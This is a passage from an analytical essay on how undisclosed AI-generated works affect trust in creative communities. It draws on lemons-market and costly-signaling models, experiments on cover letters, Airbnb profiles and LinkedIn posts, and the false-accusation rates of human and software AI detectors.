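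People used the market less when it contained more lemons, as Akerlof's argument would suggest, but they reacted much too weakly. Even when nine in ten systems were lemons, participants let the systems make a third of their decisions, although on average they would have done better alone. Their estimates of the number of lemons barely improved over the 30 rounds. People who could identify a good system with certainty still used it for only 58% of their decisions, so uncertainty about quality was not the only thing that put them off.

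Participants overestimated the share of lemons when there were few, which is the most relevant finding for creative communities. If members of an art forum do the same, honest artists will lose more from a handful of hidden AI works than the true share would justify. Participants also learned slowly, which would weaken the spiral, because it continues only if the audience keeps revising its estimate. People who underestimate the share of lemons when it is large will go on paying too much for them, which keeps some honest sellers in business.

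However, the experiment tested only half of the lemons problem. Erlei and colleagues fixed the price and included no sellers who could leave, so they explain only in theory how good sellers would withdraw if prices could fall. Their participants also learned at once whether a system had given them a wrong answer, while someone who reads a hidden AI novel may never find out that AI wrote it. A wrong answer cost participants money, whereas a reader who enjoys an AI story loses something only if she cares who wrote it. The results are therefore better evidence about how people guess at hidden shares than about whether artists will leave a gallery.

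### What could stop the spiral

Art dealers are still in business after centuries of forgeries, so hidden information does not always destroy a market. Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract its effects, including guarantees, professional licences and brand names. With a brand name, buyers know what to expect and can retaliate by going elsewhere if they are disappointed. A writer's well-known pen name can serve the same purpose for readers.

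Reputation protects the people who have it, but it can leave everyone else worse off. Suppose 20 of the 100 creators in the thin-margin community are so well known that nobody doubts them, and their reservation returns cover the same range as everyone else's. They receive the full 100 and stay. The audience might now confuse only the other 80 with AI, so AI works make up a larger share of the works it doubts. Three hidden AI works now drive out all 80, whereas they would have driven out about 36 people if nobody had a reputation. Established news organisations may benefit in a similar way. *Trusted News Sites May Benefit From AI Generated Fakes* describes a working paper suggesting that trusted outlets could gain subscribers as fakes spread. Beginners have no such reputation and can't easily build one if audiences have stopped taking chances on unknown people.

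Buyers also cannot retaliate until they find out that a work is AI-made, and if this is hidden, they may never find out. Public ratings do not help much, since a work can have a good average rating despite many complaints about AI, as with *The ChatGPT Millionaire*.

Repeat dealing is probably a better protection in small communities. Akerlof describes moneylenders in Indian villages who could lend to people a city bank would have had to refuse, because they knew their customers personally. Outsiders who tried the same business tended to attract borrowers who wouldn't repay. He also quotes a shopkeeper in a Hong Kong fishing village who gave credit "to anyone who anchors regularly in our bay". A client who has commissioned the same artist for six years, and discussed each sketch with her, is in much the same position as the shopkeeper and doesn't need to judge the artist by the community's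 average. The lemons problem should therefore be worst among strangers who deal with each other once.

Personal knowledge can fail too, as it did for Sara O'Keefe with *Wild Horse Country*. But an agent risking money and her reputation on a novel may need more certainty than a member of a writing group deciding whether to read another chapter.

Free samples, such as a picture shown before purchase or the opening chapter of a novel online, remove much of the uncertainty about whether a work is any good, but they don't reveal who made it. People who care about origin, and not only the result, are therefore almost as uncertain as before. They need a costly signal, meaning an act that people who used AI would find too burdensome to imitate.

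The argument is also weaker if much of the audience does not mind AI. Suppose that half of the audience would give 100 for a work whether a human or an AI made it, and that each creator's reward is the average of what the whole audience offers. Five hidden AI works in the thin-margin community would then drive away 25 creators instead of all 100.

Amazon's book market may be an example of the lemons problem. Dibia cites research finding that monthly book releases there tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and that more than half of the titles released in 2025 contained AI text. But revenue from the self-published novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied grew about ninefold in three years, whereas a market suffering badly from the lemons problem should shrink. Perhaps most of these readers don't care whether a person wrote the book, or haven't thought to ask. Sales figures can't show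 which is true, and the answer matters because readers who haven't thought to ask could start to. Revenue could also grow while honest authors leave, if other sellers replace them.

### Would better AI make the problem go away?

The University of Florida's *“AI slop” hurts consumers and creators. But high-quality AI could help both* describes a model by Tianxin Zou, Zijun Shi and Yue Wu in which the harm comes mainly from congestion. In the model, AI tools let beginners post large amounts of mediocre work, which clogs recommendation systems and makes good work harder to find. Both audiences and professionals lose while the tools are mediocre. As the tools improve, audiences get better material from everyone, and professionals can use AI to improve their own work.

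Hidden origin matters in this model too. Zou explains that the problem would not arise if consumers could clearly see which work came from professionals and go straight to it, so he and his colleagues want platforms to label AI content. But the beginners' work does harm here by making professional work harder to find, which could happen even if nobody felt deceived. A platform could reduce that harm by improving its search tools, without finding out how any particular work was made.

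*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) reaches a gloomier result. In its model, each additional piece of AI content makes it a little harder for everyone to find what they want. If this effect is strong enough, cheaper AI production leaves society worse off even though prices fall, and the consumers who care most about quality may leave the market. The two models don't really contradict each other, because Zou and his colleagues study the effects of AI getting better, while this paper studies the effects of it getting cheaper. In practice both are happening at once, so a community could get more good work and still become much more tiring to search.

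Better AI would also help in the two-type model if the audience cared only about results, because L would rise. With L at 60 instead of 20, five hidden AI works would leave the thin-margin community with 75 human creators. But a client who pays for a person's time and care does not value an AI picture more just because the AI now draws hands correctly. L stays the same for her, and the better tool mainly makes the deception harder to notice. The optimistic prediction is therefore more plausible for short videos that people watch to pass the time than for commissions or critique groups.

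## Why does polished work no longer prove effort?

Before image generators, someone who couldn't draw had to practise for years to make a good picture, or else pay or copy somebody who could. A client looking at a portfolio of finished illustrations therefore had fairly good reason to think the artist was skilled and had put in the hours. That evidence helped prevent the lemons problem, because clients could pick out the real artists.

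### How a costly signal works

The economist Michael Spence worked out when such evidence is reliable. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), he asked how employers can recognise able workers before hiring them. He argued that education can help even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able workers find it easier than others do.

In his main example, able workers produce 2 and the rest produce 1. Each unit of education costs an able worker 0.5 in money and effort, and costs anyone else 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to people with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. An able worker gives up 0.75 to earn 1 more, so she gets 1.5 units. The others would have to give up 1.5 for the same raise, so they get none. Employers then find that their educated workers do produce more, so they have no reason to change what they pay.

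Education is a costly signal here because it isn't worth the price to people who lack the ability. A signal separates the two groups when

cost to those who have the quality < reward < cost to those who lack it

Suppose a finished illustration earns 50. Making it takes a skilled artist time and effort worth 20. It would take an impostor 70, because he would have to learn to draw or secretly hire someone who can. The artist would gain 30 and the impostor would lose 20, so only the artist makes one. Anyone who sees the picture can therefore infer that it came from the artist.

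Clients can learn something from the picture because the two costs differ. If it cost everybody 40, both would make it and clients would learn nothing, even though it was expensive. The reward also matters, because at a price of 80 the impostor could pay his 70 and still make a profit. For this reason, polished work was never perfect proof, and forgers have long been drawn to the most expensive art.

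If AI cuts the impostor's cost from 70 to 2, he gains 48 from the same picture, so he makes it too. Economists call this pooling. People with and without the hidden quality send the same signal, so clients can't use it to tell them apart.

Clients cannot fix this by changing the price. They would have to pay less than 2 to keep the impostor out, but the artist leaves at anything below 20. If they offer an average price instead, the lemons problem returns.

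Nobody seems to have measured this for illustrators or novelists. The best evidence on what happens when a written signal becomes easy to produce comes from job applications.

### Tailored applications on Freelancer.com

Freelancer.com is a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

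To measure how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, the researchers had a language model from Meta score it from 0 to 2 on each of nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post and understood the goal. The other four covered things a worker could reuse in every application, such as relevant experience and correct English. Tailoring counted double, but a proposal got no credit for it if the worker had sent an almost identical one elsewhere. The total ran from 0 to 18. The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on a post and the application.

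Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, tailored proposals worked much as Spence's model would predict. Workers who spent longer on a proposal usually wrote a more tailored one, and this also held across different proposals by the same worker. Those who spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, so an employer who picked a tailored proposal was often picking someone who put effort into the work.

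Employers seem to have valued this. Galdin and Silbert estimated that raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores were spread) improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67. The average bid was about $149. By 2024, the same relative improvement was worth much less:

| Observed on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
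|---|---|---|
| Average time spent on an application | 88 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Average score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut with the same effect as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Did a higher score predict a five-star job? | Yes | No |

In April 2023 the site introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals. Among proposals written with it, those that took longer scored lower. Time spent still predicted five-star ratings about as well as before, but employers could no longer see that effort in the text.

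Employers still gave tailoring some weight when it no longer predicted good work, which is a little odd. They may have been slow to adjust, like the participants in Erlei and colleagues' laboratory market who kept using AI systems that were mostly low-quality. The later sample of completed jobs was also fairly small, so a weak link between tailoring and good work could have gone undetected.

### What the simulation adds

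Those results don't show whether employers ended up hiring worse workers, so Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market, fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

This is partly because more able workers in the model tended to need higher pay to take a job, so they did badly when employers had little besides price to go on. Workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost lost the most, with 24% fewer hires per application. Reputation on the site didn't prevent this, because reputation and the other visible facts about workers accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability. Employers lost little, since lower wages made up for weaker workers.

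These percentages depend on the model. The researchers could not observe ability directly, so they inferred it from how workers bid and how much time they spent. The simulation also removes the signal completely, while real employers in 2024 still gave it some weight.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened on the same site in the five months after the AI tool arrived. They used a simpler measure of tailoring, based on how many important words a letter shared with the job post. The link between tailoring and getting a private chat with the employer fell by 52%. It fell by about 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Some people who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead, but those who tailored their letters by hand probably still lost some of the reward for doing so.

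Employers turned to other evidence, and the link between a worker's reputation score and getting a chat grew 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs led to a hire, how many were completed, or what workers earned. Galdin and Silbert's simulation had predicted a drop of about 5% in winning bids. The real market may have done better than the simulation because employers could check work histories, or five months may have been too short to see the damage. Cui and colleagues did not measure the ability of the people hired, so the 19% and 14% figures are untested predictions.

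### When AI blurs a signal and when it sharpens one

AI does not always make a signal worse. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, model a person who writes a pitch, such as a cover letter or a business proposal, to convince a reader of their expertise:

quality of the pitch = effort + expertise + boost from AI + chance

The reader sees only the quality of a pitch and has to guess the expertise behind it. AI can make this harder or easier, depending on whether it improves novices' pitches or experts' pitches more. Suppose that without AI an expert's pitch would score 70 and a novice's 40. If AI adds 5 points to the expert's pitch and 30 to the novice's, they score 75 and 70, and the reader can barely tell them apart. If it adds 30 to the expert's and 5 to the novice's, they score 100 and 45, and the difference is clearer than before.

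Even if AI improves experts' and novices' pitches equally on average, polish becomes a less reliable sign of expertise, because individuals differ in how much they gain from AI. Experts must therefore gain a good deal more than novices before AI helps the reader. In theory, the reader could also benefit if AI helped novices so much that they overtook experts, since a very polished pitch would then suggest a novice.

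To test the model, Cowgill and colleagues had 343 people write cover letters or start-up pitches in 2023, in a field they knew and in one they didn't. Each person wrote first without ChatGPT and then could improve the text with it. About 800 people with experience of hiring or investing read the texts, knowing which ones had involved ChatGPT, and estimated how likely each writer was to be an expert.

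ChatGPT made the pitches slightly better and much more alike, and the readers' errors rose by 4 to 9%. The size of the increase depends on how one measures errors, and on the simplest measure it was small enough to be chance. The readers thought that about 45% of the writers were experts whether or not ChatGPT had helped, but they found it harder to tell which ones when it had.

When a writer had used ChatGPT, readers were also willing to pay 6 to 9% more for evidence that costs more to produce than text, such as a background check on a job applicant or market research on a business idea. The increase was a little over $2 per pitch. These amounts come from survey answers, so they are a better measure of how much readers trusted the pitches than of what real employers would spend.

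Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, ChatGPT helped experts more than novices, perhaps because experts knew enough of their field's English vocabulary to steer it. Readers seem to have judged these writers more accurately when ChatGPT was available, though only one of two measures showed this clearly.

Cowgill and colleagues also mention a 2022 comparison in which Cleo Abram, who makes popular science videos, and a professional artist each made pictures with and without the image generator DALL·E. About 3,000 people rated the pictures without knowing who had made them. Both did better with AI, but the artist improved more, partly because she knew which techniques and periods of art history to ask for. Comparing one artist with one beginner can't establish much, and newer image generators need less expert guidance. But the example suggests that AI pictures could still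 reveal artistic expertise.

Someone hiring a magazine's art director for their taste might learn a lot from a portfolio of AI images. But the portfolio can't show who drew a picture by hand, so a client who wants to pay for twenty hours of drawing learns nothing about the drawing from it.

### Letters that recruiters knew were human

*Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, accepted by the Journal of Labor Economics for publication in 2026) reports two experiments on cover letters. In the first, 137 students at two Dutch universities wrote letters to one of four large companies, and the researchers let some of the students use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the companies rated the letters without knowing about the experiment.

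The letters written with ChatGPT were somewhat better on average, and the weakest ones improved most. That narrowed the gap between applicants, much as in the Freelancer.com data. But the students with ChatGPT were no more likely to get an interview. ChatGPT improved the openings and closings, but it did not clearly improve the part recruiters cared about most, which was why the applicant wanted the job. So the parts of a text that AI does badly can still be a useful signal. These students used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so it is unclear how long that will remain true.

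In the second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues showed letters from the first experiment to 401 other recruiters. Some knew only that ChatGPT had helped with some of the letters, and when they guessed which ones, they were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Others knew exactly which letters involved ChatGPT. They didn't mark those letters down, but they gave higher ratings to strong letters they knew a person had written alone, and were more likely to want to interview their writers.

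The same strong letter did better when recruiters were sure of its origin than when they were unsure, which fits the idea that doubt harms honest writers. However, the researchers used only twelve letters, and just two were both strong and written without AI, so the result might be partly due to those particular letters.

### When the work is also the product

An employer reads a cover letter only to learn about the applicant, whose real work comes later. People come to a gallery or a bookshop for the polished work itself, which is also evidence about who made it.

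Spence's condition also applies to pictures, since AI reduces the effort needed to make a good one much as it does for a good letter. Buyers who only want something attractive lose nothing when a picture's quality is no longer evidence about its maker, and they may gain if prices fall. The people who lose are those who used the quality of the work to judge something else, such as whether the artist took care over it.

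Artists also have fewer ways to respond than job applicants do. A freelancer can save time by no longer tailoring proposals once employers stop rewarding it. Pooling can also take this form, as in one version of Spence's model in the textbook chapter *Signalling*, where neither type of worker gets any education. This may even be an improvement, because the information in a signal may be worth less than the resources used to send it, as Autor (2016) points out in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the time workers saved on writing made up for part of what they lost.

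An illustrator can't save effort by handing in worse pictures, because the pictures are what she sells. She could save it by using AI, but then she would no longer be offering what some of her clients want to pay for. If she keeps drawing by hand, she still puts in the full effort of 20 and gets less credit for it. Her effort is part of what those clients are buying, rather than a wasteful way of proving something else.

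A freelancer who gets a job with an AI-written proposal still has to do the job, and the employer then rates the result. When employers on Freelancer.com stopped trusting proposals, they turned to work histories, which are made up of these ratings. An illustrator's history consists mostly of other finished pictures, which AI could also have made. Pictures posted before 2022 are better evidence, but someone who started drawing last year has none that old.

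How much a community loses depends on what its members used polish to judge. In a fan fiction archive, a long and carefully plotted story used to show that the writer had worked on it for many evenings. A chatbot can now produce the same number of words in minutes, so length is no longer a sign of devotion. A critique group probably loses less, because members bring unfinished drafts and don't expect polish. They learn more about a writer from how she explains her choices and uses their suggestions, although a chatbot could help her with that too.

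Some features of finished work may stay hard to fake for a while. A client might learn something from how an artist handles an awkward request, such as keeping a character's scar and costume consistent across twelve pictures. But every improvement in AI makes this easier for impostors. Clients can also ask for evidence beyond the finished picture, such as livestreamed drawing or the files an artist saves along the way. This will separate artists from impostors only if faking the evidence is more trouble than the commission is worth, and it will keep honest artists only if providing it isn't too great a burden.

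## Does suspecting some works lower trust in all of them?

People often think they can tell human work from AI work. A reader who hears that chatbots wrote some of the stories in an archive may decide that one story sounds fine and another doesn't, and discount only the second. In the lemons argument, by contrast, an audience that can't tell the difference discounts every work equally.

Hidden AI content could make people distrust only the works they suspect (item-level distrust) or the whole collection, including works that nobody has a particular reason to doubt (community-wide distrust).

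Far fewer creators may leave when the audience suspects only some works. In the earlier thin-margin example, five hidden AI works drove out all 100 human creators because the audience cut its offer for every work from 100 to 96.2. Suppose instead that 20 of the 105 works look suspicious, and the audience correctly believes that all five AI works are among them. It then offers 80 for each of those 20 and 100 for each of the rest. The 15 honest creators whose work looks suspicious leave, and the other 85 stay. At first, the audience holds back the same total amount in both cases, but here the whole reduction falls on the 20 suspicious works.

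### Three experiments with Airbnb hosts

The best-known evidence on this predates ChatGPT. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked Americans how much they would trust hosts on a site like Airbnb, based only on short profile texts. Real hosts had written all the profiles. The researchers varied only what participants believed about how the profiles were written, so the quality of AI text can't explain the results.

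Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether each host would keep a clean and safe home, care about a guest's needs, and avoid harming or cheating them. The average of the three answers was the host's trust score.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 527 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept 389 after checks on attention and data quality. Everyone rated the same ten profiles. One group believed that the hosts had written them. The other group watched a short video about a made-up AI system that wrote profiles, and saw a reminder label on every profile. The average trust score was 66.6 in both groups.

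In the second experiment, about 200 new participants rated the same profiles after hearing that AI had written some of them, but not which or how many. They also scored each profile from 1 (definitely human) to 6 (definitely AI). The more they suspected AI, the less they trusted the host. For each step up the scale, trust was 2.5 points lower for the five hosts whom people in an earlier study had trusted most, and less than one point lower for the five they had trusted least. It's unclear whether suspicion lowered trust, since people who disliked a host may have been quicker to suspect AI.

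The third experiment dealt with that problem. Eighty people first judged how much various profiles sounded like AI, and the researchers picked the 15 most AI-sounding and the 15 most human-sounding. Another 208 people, after exclusions, then rated five of each. The average trust scores below follow from the published regression results:

| What participants believed or did | AI-sounding profiles | Human-sounding profiles | All profiles |
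|---|---|---|---|
| Believed hosts wrote everything | 71.1 | 69.3 | 70.2 |
| Believed AI wrote some, saw no labels | 70.3 | 71.5 | 70.9 |
| Believed AI wrote some, saw labels | 68.7 | 71.3 | 70.0 |
| Believed AI wrote some, first scored each profile for AI | 66.2 | 69.4 | 67.8 |

When participants believed that some profiles were written by AI and others by people, their trust in the AI-sounding profiles fell relative to the human-sounding ones. Jakesch and colleagues called this the replicant effect. The relative loss was 3.1 points without labels, 4.4 with labels, and 5.0 when participants first had to score each profile for AI authorship.

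The group without labels is the most like an audience facing hidden AI content, and it gave the weakest result. Its loss of trust is statistically clear only in an analysis that accounts for how trusting each participant is in general.

Participants complained that the supposed AI profiles lacked emotion or authenticity, but rarely that they were inaccurate. Some resented the host for using AI. One called such profiles "a bit lazy" and wondered what else the host would be lazy about. People who commission drawings have a similar worry about effort.

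Trust held up when AI had supposedly written every profile. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that participants had no reason to use authorship as a clue when it was the same for every host. That makes sense for a traveller, who wants a room and reads the profile only to learn about the host. Readers may not be as happy with an archive of stories written entirely by AI, because they come for the text itself.

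Other researchers have since reported the replicant effect in chats, online dating and email, according to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024). By contrast, *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (Diamond, 2024) found no clear effect of AI labels on how people judged a message's tone or clarity, but the study had only 26 participants and did not ask about trust.

### Did anyone else lose trust?

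The Airbnb experiments show distrust of individual profiles, but not of the whole community. The human-sounding profiles scored at least as well in the three mixed groups as in the group that suspected nothing. Without labels, even the average score for all ten profiles was slightly higher than in that group.

Some trust may have moved from one host to another. Participants who scored the profiles for AI gave an average trust score of 78 to hosts whose profiles they thought were definitely human, and 62 to those they thought were definitely AI. The group that suspected nothing gave about 70. An honest host whose writing sounds human might therefore gain from other people's suspicion. But participants may also have been more likely to call a profile human if they liked it.

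However, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss of trust for everybody. The true loss for human-sounding profiles could have been about 2.5 points in the group without labels and nearly five in the group that scored profiles for AI. In the thin-margin example, a first drop of less than four points in a hundred was enough to set off the collapse, although that example involved payments rather than trust scores.

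A larger experiment with video gives a more precise answer. Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026), in *Through the Looking-Glass*, showed 2,000 Americans short clips of people telling true or false stories about someone they knew. Some clips were the original recordings. In others, Microsoft Teams had smoothed the speaker's skin and replaced the background, or had turned the speaker into an animated avatar. Some participants saw six clips of one kind, and others saw two of each. They rated how trustworthy each speaker seemed, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 to 1:

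| Type of video | Trust when all six clips were of this type | Trust in a mixed set |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Retouched | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Avatar | 0.49 | 0.42 |

Avatars lost far more trust in the mixed set, which fits the replicant effect. Speakers in the original recordings lost about 0.01, which could easily be chance, and a true loss of more than 0.03 is unlikely. This is fairly good evidence that AI content doesn't damage trust in the human content around it when people can see which is which.

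Participants in the mixed set counted the avatars almost perfectly, so they could tell at a glance which speakers were human. But a reader who hears that an archive contains five hidden AI stories has no easy way to tell which stories people wrote.

The participants also judged speakers to be telling the truth about equally often in every condition, between 58% and 62% of the time. They could believe an avatar's story without trusting the person behind it. Readers in a fan fiction archive might similarly keep enjoying stories but feel less willing to spend an evening commenting on them.

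### Does an AI label make people doubt everything online?

Distrust across a community might also appear as a general worry about online content. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt looked for this worry in a mid-2024 survey of 3,861 British adults, reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025). Their participants came from a panel recruited from random addresses, which represents the public better than the volunteers in most such experiments.

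All participants read a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment to every citizen, on a page designed to look like the BBC's. For about half, the article ended with a note and an icon saying ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 on a four-point scale. It had no clear effect on support for the policy or concern about misinformation in online news.

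One labelled article made people doubt it a little but did not make them more worried about the rest. This is modest evidence against community-wide distrust. People can worry about misinformation without wondering whether a person wrote what they are reading, and vice versa. A label also gives readers some hope that other AI articles will be labelled, whereas the exposure of a hidden AI work suggests there may be more hidden works.

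Wang and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies in which labelling a text as misinformation also lowered trust in unrelated information. An accusation in an art forum may be more like those labels than like a neutral note about ChatGPT, because it implies that somebody tried to deceive the audience. If so, exposing a hidden AI picture could lower trust in other pictures more than labelling one would, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

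The strongest argument that distrust spreads across a whole community is still mostly theoretical. *The AI-mediated communication dilemma* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that AI puts trust in online communication at risk, particularly on social media. The laboratory market run by Erlei and colleagues offers some support. People used the whole market less when the share of lemons was higher, though they were choosing between AI advisers rather than judging other people. The Airbnb and video experiments did not vary a comparable share.

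These results suggest that people distrust particular items when they notice a cue, such as an AI-sounding phrase or an obvious avatar. Many participants in the laboratory market saw only the systems' names and had to judge them largely as a group. If so, members of an art forum might mostly distrust individual pictures while they still believe they can recognise AI ones, even if they are often wrong. As AI pictures improve and members lose that confidence, their distrust could spread to the whole forum.

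### AI text that nobody asked about

Two studies of LinkedIn found no penalty for AI writing. In the first, *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues had two AI models rewrite six real posts from before 2020, using four different instructions. They then showed 214 regular LinkedIn users one original post and three rewritten ones, without mentioning AI or labeling any of the posts.

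The rewritten posts scored 0.02 points higher for trustworthiness on a five-point scale, which is practically no difference. The true difference is unlikely to be more than about an eighth of a point in either direction. In one version, the researchers told the model to add an idea that was not in the original. Readers trusted these posts more than those from the simplest instruction, although no human author had checked the new idea.

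The participants then saw the same posts again and judged whether a person had written each one without AI. They were right 49% of the time, wrong 38% of the time and undecided for the rest. When they had an opinion about an original post, they called it human three times as often as they called it AI, but they called the rewritten posts human and AI about equally often.

This doesn't contradict the replicant effect, because Jakesch and colleagues changed what readers believed about human texts, while Joos and colleagues changed the texts and left readers' beliefs alone. Readers penalised human writing that they suspected was AI, but did not penalise AI-altered writing when they had no particular reason to suspect it.

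Joos and colleagues offer the same explanation, that readers must actively ask who wrote a text before the penalty applies. They found a hint of this in their own data, where participants who said they had judged the posts by whether they sounded like AI gave lower ratings to the rewritten ones. But 64% of participants said they had judged posts this way, a high share if participants generally weren't thinking about AI. They answered that question after the exercise in spotting AI, which may have affected their memory of the earlier ratings.

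The study also provides little evidence about undisclosed content written entirely by AI. A person wrote the first draft of every post, and in three of the four versions the model was only supposed to improve the wording. Readers might react differently to posts that AI wrote from scratch.

In the other LinkedIn study, Wu and colleagues linked signs of AI to slightly more engagement (reactions and comments). They also followed about 45,000 authors over time. Those whose use of AI clearly rose got 5.6% more engagement per post in the later half of their posting history, while those whose use clearly fell got 6.4% less. AI may not be the cause, since authors who care more about attention may both use more AI and try harder in other ways. The detector also made errors, putting 6.6% of posts from before ChatGPT in its most AI-like class.

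Engagement doesn't measure trust, because a comment that accuses the author of using a chatbot counts the same as one that thanks her. Joos and colleagues cite a separate experiment with 680 people in which AI tools on social media increased engagement but made the content seem less authentic and lower in quality.

Neither LinkedIn study could have detected community-wide distrust. Wu and colleagues compared each author's posts with one another, so a site-wide decline would have affected both sides of the comparison. Joos and colleagues showed every participant a mix of original and rewritten posts, so they had no comparison group that saw only human writing.

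### Why creative communities ask more often

If the penalty depends on people asking who made a work, it should be more common in creative communities than in an ordinary feed, because their members get many more reminders to ask. A forum may post a rule against AI pictures at the top of the page, and members may make accusations in the comments, as they did in the art subreddits. A client who pays for an artist's time also has a direct interest in whether the artist spent that time on the work. Someone scrolling past a product launch post on LinkedIn has little reason to wonder who drafted it.

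This may also help explain why opinion of *Shy Girl* changed so quickly. Searching the book for signs of AI may have changed how readers read it, although some later readers may simply have been more critical.

One of Wang and colleagues' results doesn't fit this explanation well. They gave about half of their participants a short text about generative AI before the article, expecting it to make the label more damaging. Instead, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points among people who had read the text, compared with 0.24 among those who hadn't. Wang and colleagues suggest that the text made AI seem more normal. Participants read that news organisations had begun to use AI, but they weren't asked to decide whether a particular article was human-written. Thinking about AI in general may therefore have a different effect from inspecting a work for signs of it. This would plausibly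 reconcile the results, but none of these experiments tested it directly.

People will wonder whether a human wrote something more often in some creative communities than in others. Someone buying a cheap thriller on Amazon may think about its author no more than a LinkedIn user thinks about who wrote a post, at least until a review mentions AI. Members of a critique group may ask less often than users of a public forum because they know each other, but if they start asking, they will be doubting someone they have to see again the next week.

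There is no direct evidence on whether members of creative communities, such as an art forum or a fan fiction archive, lose trust in work they do not suspect. These experiments covered only hosts, speakers, news and professional posts. The Airbnb experiments also did not establish how many AI works it takes to lower trust, because participants heard only that AI had written "some" of the profiles, so one hidden story in a hundred might do almost as much harm as twenty, or almost none.

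Researchers could test this fairly easily by showing members of several fan fiction archives the same human-written stories, telling different groups that AI had written none, one in a hundred or one in five of them, and measuring how long people spend reading and commenting. If readers spent less time even on stories nobody suspected as the stated share of AI stories rose, that would be good evidence of community-wide distrust. If they spent less time only on the stories they suspected, the harm to honest writers would fall mainly on those whose prose sounds like a chatbot's.

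## How many accusations of AI use are wrong, and who bears them?

When AI works are rare, most accusations can be wrong even if the accusers are fairly good judges. Suppose a gallery holds 10,000 pictures and AI made 100 of them, a base rate of 1%. Someone who misjudges 13% of both kinds of picture will flag 87 of the AI pictures as AI, but also 1,287 of the 9,900 human ones, so only about 6% of their accusations will be right. With an error rate of 38.7%, less than 2% will be right.

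Those two error rates come from *Seeing is not always believing* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2023), and Shen and colleagues still quote them. Fifty people each judged whether 100 images were real photographs or made by the image generator Midjourney. They got 38.7% wrong, while the best detection software the researchers trained got 13% wrong. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the test used photographs, not art, and image generators have improved a lot since 2023.

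Accusations are far more reliable if the judge rarely flags human work. Someone who catches 95 of the 100 AI pictures and flags only one human picture in 1,000 is right about 90% of the time. The base rate also matters a great deal:

| Share of works that AI made | Correct accusations if the judge errs 38.7% of the time | Correct accusations if the judge errs 13% of the time | Correct accusations if the judge misses 5% of AI works and flags 0.1% of human ones |
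|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 6% | 91% |
| 10% | 15% | 43% | 99% |
| 50% | 61% | 87% | 99.9% |

The top row is probably closest to the art forums on Reddit in 2022 and 2023, where admitted and suspected AI posts together made up about half a percent of images. The bottom row is closer to new uploads on Deezer.

### Why false alarms matter more than misses

A single error rate combines false alarms, where a judge calls human work AI, with misses, where he calls AI work human. If the judge with the 13% error rate caught every AI picture but still flagged 13% of the human ones, the share of his accusations that were correct would rise only from 6% to 7%. If he still missed 13% of the AI pictures but flagged only 1% of the human ones, that share would rise to 47%.

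Detectors usually give each work a score, and the user decides how high a score counts as AI. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed AI works. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) suggest that institutions first decide how many errors of each kind they will tolerate. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where they did the research, they tested four text detectors on about 2,000 human passages, including extracts from novels, and on AI versions of the same material. Only Pangram, the detector that scored *Shy Girl*, kept false alarms to one in 200 human passages without losing accuracy. Even that limit would allow about 50 false accusations in a collection of 9,900 human works and 100 AI works.

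### Judging pictures and music

The most useful test for artists is in *Organic or Diffused* (Ha, Passananti and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 280 works directly from 53 artists and generated 350 AI images in the same seven styles. They showed samples to 177 members of the public, 3,803 professional artists and 13 artists experienced in spotting AI images, and ran the whole set through several detectors. The error rates below exclude "not sure" answers, and the last column applies them to the gallery of 10,000 pictures.

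| Judge | Human works flagged | AI works missed | Correct accusations if AI made 1% of works |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 41% | 41% | 1% |
| Professional artists | 24% | 25% | 3% |
| Expert artists | 21% | 15% | 4% |
| Illuminarty (detector) | 67% | 5% | 1% |
| Optic (detector) | 24% | 1% | 4% |
| Hive (detector) | 0% | 3% | Probably half or more |

Hive flagged none of the 280 human pictures, but that is too few to show that it never would. Its true false-alarm rate could still be 1%, in which case about half of its flags in the gallery would be wrong.

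Ha and colleagues found that experts often mistook a person's errors and lower skill for signs of AI, which puts beginners at risk of being falsely accused. In one painting of a moonlit bedroom, the shadow of a window latch was slightly out of line with the latch. Experts took this for a typical AI inconsistency, but the human artist had been careless.

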